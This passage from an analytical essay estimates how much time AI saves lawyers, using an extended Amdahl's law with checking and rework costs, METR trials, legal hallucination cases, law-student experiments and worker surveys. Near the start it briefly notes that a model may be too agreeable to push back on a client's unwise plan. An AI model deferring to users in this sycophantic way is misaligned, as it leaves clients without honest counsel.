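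Remus and Levy point out, however, that some clients want reassurance from a lawyer, some need to reassure other people, and some want to be able to argue later that they acted on a lawyer's advice. They also cite research in which prison inmates cared more about a lawyer's honesty, concern and willingness to spend time with them before court than about the lawyer's skills.

A client's wish for reassurance may weaken as people get used to talking to AI. Better software won't by itself give people who relied on it the legal defence that they followed a lawyer's advice. Some clients also need someone to push back when they propose something illegal or unwise, even if they don't want it. The pay dispute in *DLawBench* suggests that a model may be too agreeable to do this.

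Evidence on whether people accept AI in conversation is mixed:

- Some of the job applicants could choose their interviewer, and Chicago Booth reports that 80% chose the AI. Possible reasons include convenience and a belief that it would be fairer.
- For *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), AI interviewed 66 people about their work. Afterwards, 38% leaned towards a human interviewer, 20% leaned towards AI and the rest were in the middle. Some complained of generic or repetitive questions.
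- In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew they were talking to AI rated it as polite, clear and impartial. They gave it lower marks for compassion, though still above the midpoint of the scale.

The job applicants' choice deserves the most weight because they had something to lose. But they were choosing between AI and a recruiter they had never met, who might reject them. A defendant choosing a lawyer wants someone on their side, possibly for months, so they probably care more about compassion and less about convenience than the applicants did.

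People may also care that a human is involved without needing much of that human's time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an AI-based rejection if a human manager had reviewed it. If legal clients feel the same way, a firm could reduce the hours a lawyer spends on each client by letting AI handle routine questions and having the lawyer call when there is a decision to make.

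### What a duty to sign prevents

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a represented client's lawyer to sign every pleading and motion. By filing it, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments are defensible and that the factual claims have support or are likely to have it. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs with invented citations. An AI system can't hold a licence or pay a fine, so a lawyer has to remain responsible however good the system gets.

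But the rule doesn't require the lawyer to write the document, and partners have long signed briefs that associates drafted. The time AI can save therefore depends on how long a responsible lawyer needs to check the work.

Suppose a motion takes a lawyer ten hours without AI. With AI, the lawyer spends half an hour on instructions and two hours on checking, so *c* is 0.25. One draft in ten turns out to be useless, and the lawyer writes that motion from scratch, so *e* is 0.1 and *w* is 1. Ignoring the few minutes the AI takes, the average time per motion, as a fraction of the original, is:

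*c* + *e* × *w* = 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35

The duty to sign has kept lawyers from being fully replaced, but the average motion now takes 3.5 hours, 65% less than before, and signing it takes a few seconds. Seven lawyers could do the work of twenty who only wrote motions, with one of them personally checking and signing each document.

If the lawyer also had to read every cited case in full, instructions and checking might take six hours. The average would then be seven hours, and the firm would need 14 of the 20 lawyers. So the saving depends much more on how thorough the check has to be than on whether the duty exists. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that the appropriate amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so *c* could fall as tools become more reliable.

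People who mostly check AI's work may get worse at spotting its mistakes. Autor's slides describe a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The evidence is weak because there was no comparison group and nobody knows how many patients actually had growths. If lawyers lost skill in a similar way, they would have to spend longer checking or accept that their signature guarantees less.

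The duty to sign has another gap, because Rule 11 lets people who represent themselves sign their own papers. Someone who drafts a claim with AI and files it alone meets the requirement for a responsible person without using any of a lawyer's time. Companies generally can't do this, because federal courts require them to appear through a lawyer. Other rules on who may practise law also slow the adoption of AI, but they don't determine how long a lawyer must spend on each document.

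### Whether relational time is a fixed floor

One argument against large job losses is that relational work requires a minimum number of hours, whatever happens to the rest of the job. Economic history offers some support. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), David Deming found that jobs with a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs that involved a lot of mathematics but less interaction shrank by 3.3 points.

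However, computers in those years couldn't hold a useful conversation, so the trend is weak evidence of how conversational AI will affect such jobs. Deming's explanation is also mainly about teamwork. In his model, social skills make it easier for colleagues to trade tasks, which lets each of them specialise. Firms would need less of this trading if AI let them work with smaller teams.

The sociologist Allison Pugh makes a stronger case in *The Last Human Job* (2024), based on interviews with and observation of therapists, doctors, teachers, chaplains and others. Pugh calls what they do "connective labor", forming an emotional understanding of another person to help them. On this view, the work succeeds partly because people feel understood by another human, so a machine that gives the same advice hasn't provided the same service. But Pugh also describes employers who constrain this work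 with scripts, data entry and tight schedules, which suggests that employers may not keep paying for connection even if it is as valuable as Pugh argues.

Professionals spend some of their time dealing with people because that is how the work has always been done. Remus and Levy describe Modria, a company that sold software for settling disputes between online shops and their customers. One of its rules could give a full refund if the customer was low-risk and had never filed a dispute before, and the amount was under ten dollars. The shop had replaced the negotiation with a rule, so the software didn't need a negotiator's ability to read emotions. But these disputes were too small for anyone to hire a lawyer, and a rule like this would be much harder to write for a divorce or a merger.

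A fixed floor on relational time therefore seems too strong an assumption for lawyers as a whole, though it may be close to right for some kinds of case. In the invoices Remus and Levy studied, negotiation, fact investigation and advising clients took up 21.5% of billed hours at the largest firms. If that time can't shrink and AI halves everything else, 61% of the hours remain. If relational time also halves, 50% remain, so the firm needs about a fifth fewer lawyers than with a fixed floor. If AI did everything else instantly, halving relational time would halve the number of lawyers needed. The assumption therefore matters most in extreme forecasts of how much work AI will replace, which are the forecasts the floor's defenders want to rebut.

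The time professionals spend on client relationships could also grow. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said AI could help them put letters to clients into plainer language. They also described having to talk clients out of answers they got from ChatGPT.

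## Instructing, checking and redoing AI work

A lawyer who gives a task to AI has to explain it, read what comes back, and redo it if it's wrong. The basic form of Amdahl's law leaves this time out. Including it gives:

remaining time = (1 − *s*) + *s*(1/*m* + *c* + *e* × *w*)

As before, *s* is the substitutable share, *m* is AI's speed on it, *c* is the time for instructions and checking, *e* is the failure rate, and *w* is the time to redo a failure. Both *c* and *w* are fractions of the original task time.

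Take a lawyer who spends half the week on substitutable work. AI does it 100 times faster, instructions and checking take a fifth of the original time, and the lawyer has to rewrite one output in ten from scratch:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.655

The lawyer still needs 65.5% of the original hours, or 26.2 hours for what used to be a 40-hour week. The speed-up is 1.53, compared with 1.98 if nobody had to check or redo anything. Even infinitely fast AI would only reduce the hours to 65% of the original. If AI could do all of the lawyer's work (*s* = 1), the speed-up would still be only 1/0.31, or about 3.2, with a multiplier of 100.

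### The break-even point

AI saves time on a task only if:

1/*m* + *c* + *e* × *w* < 1

The next table uses *s* = 0.5, *m* = 100 and *w* = 1, with invented values for the rest.

| Checking time *c* | Failure rate *e* | Time per task | Share of all hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 54% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 65.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 85.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 100.5% |

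In the last row, the lawyer would be slightly better off without AI. The value of *w* can be below one if part of a failed draft is usable, or above one if the lawyer also has to undo the draft's consequences.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, derive almost the same condition from a model of a firm with junior workers and senior experts. AI does a share *r* of the tasks. A junior spends *t*ᵥ checking each one and *t*ᵣ redoing it if it's wrong, which happens with probability *h*. The junior time the firm needs is:

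(1 − *r*) + (*t*ᵥ + *h* × *t*ᵣ) × *r*

This is the extended formula with different letters and without 1/*m*, because the model counts only people's time. The firm should use AI if *h* is below (1 − *t*ᵥ)/*t*ᵣ. One of the paper's charts uses 0.5 for checking and 0.8 for redoing, so the firm could tolerate an error rate of up to 62.5%. That seems high, but the model assumes that the check catches every error.

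The limit gets stricter when AI takes on tasks that the firm's juniors couldn't do themselves, because the firm then has to hire juniors who know enough to check the work, and in the model they cost more. If AI does 90% of the tasks with an error rate of 20%, the same values imply that junior hours fall by 31% but the firm's spending on juniors hardly changes. Nearly all of the saving comes from spending less on senior experts, whom the better-qualified juniors consult less often.

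### Why a check can take as long as the work

Older software that follows fixed rules usually either gets the answer right or fails obviously. Xu and colleagues point out that a language model's errors look just like its correct output to anyone without expertise in the subject. A proofreader can find a misspelt name in a legal memo, but only someone who knows the law is likely to notice that the memo applies the wrong test.

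The checker often has to rebuild the reasoning too. If a memo concludes that a client can still sue because a court decision extended the deadline, the lawyer has to find the decision, read it, confirm that no later court overruled it, and compare its facts with the client's. Omissions are even harder to check for, because to be confident that the memo didn't miss a contrary decision, the lawyer has to search for one, which is most of the research that AI was supposed to save.

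Some errors will get past any check. Let *u* be the share of outputs with an undetected error, minus the same share for lawyers' own work, and let *L* be the average time lost to one such error, as a multiple of the original task time. The extra errors then add an average of *u* × *L* times the original task time to each task. In the first example, AI saves 69% of the time on each task. If the task is a ten-hour brief and the firm loses 200 hours to each missed error, *L* is 20, and one extra missed error in every 29 briefs cancels the whole saving. If the firm loses 1,000 hours to each, one in every 145 briefs cancels it.

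### METR's trials with software developers

The most informative trials of AI's effect on working time come from software development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the first of them between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 issues, such as bugs to fix, from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI.

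The issues took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects well and could work quickly without help, so prompting and checking took a lot of time relative to doing the work themselves. In the formula, 1/*m* + *c* + *e* × *w* was about 1.19.

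This result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

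METR considers its estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users were less likely to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

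METR also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. These estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the time staff spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, since staff did some tasks only because AI made them easy, and the model's estimates were usually higher than people's own.

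The method may also miss some checking. It counted ten-minute periods in which the user typed at least one message, so half an hour spent reading code without typing might not count.

METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI, four times faster than before, and another four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so *s* in Amdahl's law is 0.8 and the overall speedup is 2.5 times. Using coding's current share of the day, 0.5, would give a speedup of only 1.6 times. A time study done after people adopt AI will therefore underestimate *s*.

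Doing more tasks isn't the same as producing more value. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked respondents separately about speed and about the value of their work to themselves, their team or their managers.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve relating a model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can run.

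*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

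At the 50% horizon, *e* is 0.5 by definition. With *c* = 0.2, *w* = 1 and *m* = 100, tasks take 0.71 of their original time on average, so AI can be useful even when it fails half the time. Knowing which tasks will fail saves more time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could identify the tasks it always fails and do them by hand would cut the average from 0.71 to 0.64. Repeatedly asking GPT-5 to retry those tasks would only increase *c*.

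The horizon lengths are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

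These tasks are tidier than most professional work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed also had little prior knowledge of the projects. METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

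OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives failure rates for the work its researchers hand to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. With the same illustrative *c* and *w*, a training-run check would take 0.42 of its original time. An inference task would take 0.96, so handing it to an agent would hardly be worthwhile.

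Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data undermine forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from the chart are 33 times as long as those AI can handle inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it can handle at Google. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the models' horizons from a general index of AI capability, and some of the tasks staff assigned may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, a forecaster who took *e* from a benchmark would greatly overestimate the work that AI can do reliably in an office.

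### Errors in legal research and court filings

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools in 2024 with just over 200 questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, even though both retrieved real legal documents before answering.

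Newer tools do better, and lawyers make mistakes too. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a legal research benchmark in which AI products answered around 80% of the questions accurately, compared with 71% for lawyers working without AI. In the drafting benchmark that LawNext described, the best tool's first drafts were reliable slightly more often than the best lawyer's. So a 20% AI failure rate doesn't by itself mean a firm has to check more than it already does. But a firm usually knows which subjects each of its lawyers is weak on, and it may not know this about a tool it has just bought.

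The errors documented in court records are mostly cruder. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material, which listed more than 500 by November 2025. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer, and the total can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

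In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one established law firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at another, who used its citations in a brief without checking them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The special master overseeing the dispute came close to relying on the faulty citations, and ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 towards the other side's costs. At $500 an hour, that is 62 hours of work, or nine times the time AI would save on a ten-hour brief in the first example.

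Confirming that a case exists takes about a minute, so checking all 27 citations would have taken less than half an hour. On a ten-hour brief, that would add about 0.05 to *c*. Reading each case to see whether it supports the argument might take ten minutes, or four and a half hours in total, which would add 0.45. The sanctions show that some lawyers don't even confirm that the cases exist. They are much weaker evidence of how often lawyers skip the reading, because a judge is less likely to notice when a brief slightly overstates what a real case supports.

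### Poor output that colleagues have to fix

Someone who passes on AI output without checking it saves their own time but takes up a colleague's. In *Harvard Business Review*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) called such output "workslop", work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. In their survey of 1,150 US office workers, 40% had received some in the previous month, and recipients spent nearly two hours dealing with each incident.

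In a January 2026 report based on surveys, Workday estimated that rework, such as correcting and rewriting AI output, used up nearly 40% of the time that AI saved.

BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, ran the workslop survey with researchers at Stanford University. Workday, which sells personnel software with AI features, paid for its own survey. Both companies benefit if employers believe that using AI well requires better training or tools. The answers also depend on memory, and a recipient may blame AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote without it.

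Even so, both surveys point to extra work for recipients that is easy to miss in a study of individual users. If a memo used to take four hours, and the sender now spends 20 minutes on it and the recipient two hours repairing it, the firm still saves 100 minutes. If the memo used to take two hours, the firm loses 20 minutes, although the sender would record a sixfold speed-up.

### Whether checking will get cheaper

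Both *c* and *e* may be falling as AI models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't measure the gain over working without AI. The work was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can time a program.

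Better tools can reduce *c* directly. A research tool that links each claim to the relevant paragraph saves the lawyer from searching for it, and software can look up every citation in a brief before anyone reads it. A firm can also run a second model over a draft to flag doubtful passages, though the second model may miss the same errors as the first.

If these improvements cut *c* from 0.2 to 0.05 and *e* from 0.1 to 0.02, the lawyer in the first example would need 54% of the original hours instead of 65.5%, recovering most of the time lost to checking and rework. The speed-up would be 1.85, close to Amdahl's ceiling of 2. For someone whose whole job is substitutable, the speed-up would rise from 3.2 to 12.5. These improvements therefore matter most for jobs with a high *s* and do little for a lawyer who spends half the week on other things.

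However, checking doesn't always get cheaper as AI makes fewer errors. A reader who hasn't seen a mistake for a month may start skimming, and Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping people vigilant can cost more as errors become rarer. A firm could reasonably stop checking if the remaining errors were rare and did little harm. If they could do serious harm, it would need good evidence of how often they occur, which it can get only by continuing to check some of the output carefully.

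Longer tasks can also be harder to check. A lawyer can check a two-page summary in one sitting, but the result of a week's work by an agent may depend on hundreds of small decisions. As tasks get longer, *c* may become a smaller fraction of the original time if the lawyer can test the result directly, but it may not fall at all if the lawyer has to follow the decisions.

### Which legal work is cheap to check

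Checking is cheap when the lawyer can compare the output with something fixed, or when a sample is enough.

| Work | How a lawyer can check it | Likely *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling dates and payment terms from a contract | Open the linked clause for each one | Low |
| Sorting documents for discovery | Read a random sample | Low |
| Filling in a standard court form | Ask the client to confirm the facts | Low |
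| Reviewing a contract for unusual risks | Reread it for anything the software missed | Medium to high |
| Researching an unsettled point of law | Read the cases and search for others | High |
| Advising whether to settle | Work through the decision again | High |

If software rejects 100,000 documents as irrelevant in legal discovery, a lawyer can check its work by reading 1,500 of them at random, which takes 1.5% of the time needed to read them all. If none are relevant, the lawyer can be 95% confident that the software wrongly rejected at most about 0.2%, or 200 documents. Sampling works when missing a few documents does little harm, but not for confidential advice that the client must not hand over, because disclosing a single document can do serious damage.

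Checking only a sample of a brief doesn't work either, since a judge can reject it over one bad citation. Nobody can test settlement advice by waiting for the result, because bad advice can still lead to a good outcome and the client never finds out what would have happened in court.

The quick checks don't cover most of the hours. In the invoices Remus and Levy studied, document review and due diligence took up 6.1% of billed time at the largest firms, while legal analysis, strategy and legal writing took up 39.9%. Some of the larger share is probably ordinary reading and summarising that lawyers billed as analysis, and links to the source would make those parts quicker to check. To check the rest, a lawyer has to know enough to have done the work, and often has to redo much of it.

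## Time saved on a task and time saved in a week

In randomised trials with law students, AI has typically cut the time a legal task takes by between 10% and 40%. Surveys of whole working weeks find much smaller savings: about 3% to 5% for people who use AI and about 2% for the workforce as a whole. Both findings can be right because people do most of their work without AI. Forecasts of job losses depend on the weekly figure, since employers pay for the whole week.

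### Trials with law students

In *Lawyering in the Age of AI* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 59 University of Minnesota students each did four tasks that a junior lawyer might get, two with OpenAI's GPT-4 and two without. The study took place in the summer of 2023, a few months after the model came out. The students first watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4. They timed their own work, and the researchers paid them a flat fee so that they had no reason to work slowly.

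| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a complaint for a lawsuit | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Drafting a simple contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Writing a page of an employee handbook | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Writing a memo of advice to a client | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

The time savings were statistically significant on all four tasks, but grades improved significantly only on the contract task. The weakest students improved the most in quality, while fast and slow students saved similar shares of their time.

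These savings account for the time students spent instructing GPT-4 and checking its work, so they correspond to 1 − (1/*m* + *c* + *e* × *w*) in the earlier formula. They don't account for a supervisor's review. The students saved the smallest share of time on the longest task, so the total time fell by only 19%, from 512 minutes to 415, although the four percentages average 22%.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools from 2024. o1-preview was an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI was a legal product that bases its answers on real sources it retrieves. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students completed six assignments. On five of them, o1-preview cut the time by 12% to 28% and Vincent AI by 14% to 37%. Quality rose on four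 of the six, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. The work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with three for Vincent AI.

LawNext reported that o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140% in the same trial, which is easy to misread as time saved. If a lawyer became 140% more productive purely by working faster, each task would take 58% less time. The measured time saving was at most 28%, which by itself would raise output per hour by only 39%. The rest of the gain has to come from better work, which is valuable to clients but doesn't free any hours.

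Later trials used newer models. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to build a tool that helps courts review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers must check that the debt collector's papers meet a list of legal requirements. For each requirement, the tool gives a recommendation and links it to the relevant quotes and tables in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the tool took 25.9% less time per requirement and were 6.0% more accurate.

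The tool saved the most time, around 30%, on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. It saved only 7% on checking whether the file proved that the defendant had agreed to the debt, and that result wasn't statistically significant. A reviewer can settle that question by looking in one place.

How a tool presents its output can matter as much as the model it uses. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students a task based on legal complaints and found that highlighting the text with AI cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the same complaints saved no time. One likely reason is that students who got a summary still read the complaint.

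In another trial from 2026, about 100 students had up to 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a memo, some of them using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the students with AI finished faster and did 50% to 70% better work. They also did better on a follow-up memo that everyone wrote without AI. All the students then had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with AI, and some of the strongest drafts got worse. Lawyers may therefore lose time by using AI to revise work that is already good.

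All of these tools are out of date. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that Google had already released two newer versions of Gemini by the time the Gemini trial came out in April 2026. The trials hint that better models improve the quality of the work more than they increase the time saved. GPT-4 saved students 12% to 32% of their time and barely changed their grades. The tools from 2024 saved a similar share of time but improved quality on most assignments. This is weak evidence because the tasks and students differed, but it makes sense that a better draft improves the final memo more than it shortens the reading and thinking behind it.

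### Surveys and payroll records

Economists have mostly measured weekly savings by surveying workers. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that US workers who used generative AI saved an average of 5.4% of their work hours in November 2024, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers, including those who didn't use it, was 1.4%. Users estimated how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI.

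The saving has grown since then. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data series based on the same survey, puts it at 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. The later figure is about 52 minutes a week for the average worker.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, got similar results from 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used AI for work in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time. Since these users were 37.4% of the workforce, the average across all workers was again 1.4%. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a small group saved more than 20%.

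Suh and Oh also report a mean saving of 1.9% across 156 types of task, from data analysis (11.8%) to physical work on which AI saved no time or even added time. This is not the share of time saved in a week, because the mean counts each type of task equally, however many hours people spend on it.

On average, a single task accounted for about 70% of the time a user saved, and the share was almost the same (69%) for legal and public administration professionals. In a 40-hour week, that is a little over an hour saved on one task and less than half an hour on everything else.

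Surveys like these depend on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may not. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower. Researchers in Denmark have a better check because they can link survey answers to administrative records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI chatbots saved an average of 3% of time, but found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours in any occupation and could rule out effects larger than 1%. An updated summary of the paper extends the results to two years after adoption and rules out effects above 2%, even for intensive users and people who reported large gains.

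The Danish result shows that time savings of 3% had not yet led employers in Denmark to pay for noticeably fewer hours. The savings could still be real, because someone who finishes an hour early and stays at their desk has the same recorded hours as before.

### How an 80% saving becomes 2% of a week

The weekly saving from using AI on a task is the product of three numbers:

weekly saving = share of the week the task fills × share of that work done with AI × time saved per use

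Suppose a lawyer spends 10% of the week drafting contracts and uses AI for a quarter of that drafting, which cuts the time needed for that quarter by 80%. The weekly saving is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.02, or 2%. In a 40-hour week, the lawyer has four hours of drafting, uses AI for one hour's worth of it, and saves 48 minutes.

The next table varies each of the three numbers. All of them are invented.

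| Share of the week | Share done with AI | Time saved per use | Weekly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 80% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

The first column equals *s* if it covers all of the substitutable work. A weekly saving of 2% is therefore compatible with very different values of *s*. A forecaster can't infer a low *s* from a low weekly saving without knowing how much people use AI.

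The American survey suggests that the weekly saving is small because workers use AI for only a small part of the week. Slashdot's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* reports that the same research estimated workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI. An hour with AI then replaces an hour and 20 minutes without it, a time saving of 25%, which is well within the range of the law student trials. If each hour of AI use saves 20 minutes, users who save 2.2 hours a week are using AI for only about six and a half of their 40 hours.

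Surveys and trials give roughly similar estimates of how much time AI saves when people use it. The share of time saved over a week is smaller mainly because people do most of their work without AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes use as widespread but shallow. For more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks.

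This comparison is somewhat circular, because researchers derive the 33% from the hours that people say they saved. People also choose when to use AI, so the remaining work might benefit less. If they used AI for all 40 hours, they probably wouldn't save 25% of that time.

Even a large time saving on a task may save little time in a week if the task is rare. Best Law Firms' *Law Firm AI ROI* repeats an example from Harvard's Center on the Legal Profession in which AI cut the time an associate needed to respond to a complaint from 16 hours to three or four minutes. That leaves no time to check the document carefully, but even if the figure is right, an associate who writes one response a month would save only about 9% of a 40-hour week on average.

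The debt cases take less staff time than many people would guess. Staff at the Los Angeles court, the largest trial court in the United States, handle as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. That is 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If the tool saved court staff as large a share of their time as it saved the students, it would free about 520 hours, or a quarter of that job.

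The court might not want to save those hours. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 cases sampled from its default judgment requests and found six with defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, but it had refused none. A judge could reasonably ask staff to keep spending four minutes and catch more errors.

### AI note-taking for doctors

Medical notes are a good test of this reasoning because doctors spend a large part of the day on them and software logs that time. An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA Health to one of two scribes or to neither for two months, starting in November 2024 (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025).

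Doctors with an AI scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. With the other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the reduction was 1.7% and not statistically significant. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the trial doesn't show that one is better than the other.

Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which helps explain why both results look disappointing for software that writes the whole first draft. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it must have cut note-writing time by roughly a third in the visits where doctors used it, which is close to the largest savings in the legal trials.

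The logs cover only the notes, so estimating the effect on the whole day requires another source. In the offices that Sinsky and colleagues observed, records and desk work took up 49.2% of the day. If we guess that a third of this time went to writing notes, then notes would fill about 16% of the day, and the 9.5% reduction would save 1.6% of the day, or seven and a half minutes in eight hours. If doctors used the scribe for every visit and it always saved a third of the writing time, they would save a little over 5%, or about 25 minutes.

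A scribe that eliminated note-writing would still save only the 16%. More use and better software could therefore raise the saving tenfold, but most of the doctor's work would remain. To save much more, AI would also have to help with reading records, answering messages and seeing patients.

### Where the saved time goes

A worker who saves two hours can do more work, do the same work more carefully, take a break or go home. To find out which, Suh and Oh asked people how much time they had saved and how their output had changed. The correlation was 0.008, so people who saved more time didn't report producing more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly spend the saved time on leisure at work, because many have a fixed amount to do and no reward for doing more.

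Their data support only part of this. The share of the workday that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, but they saved about an hour and a half. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because errors in people's estimates push it towards zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI, which suggests that some were still learning to use it or found the question hard to answer.

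Other research finds people working more. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, describes a study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who followed a 200-person technology company for eight months after its staff began using generative AI. Employees worked faster, but they also did more work without being told to. They took on tasks that used to belong to others; for example, product managers wrote code and researchers did engineering work. They also ran several AI tasks at once and wrote prompts during lunch breaks and evenings, partly because typing to a chatbot didn't feel like work.

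Martin, who runs a legal AI company, expects the same from lawyers, with associates attempting work that used to go to their seniors and solo practitioners accepting cases outside their field. His prediction is plausible, but the study covers a single technology company, where people could expand their jobs more easily than most lawyers can.

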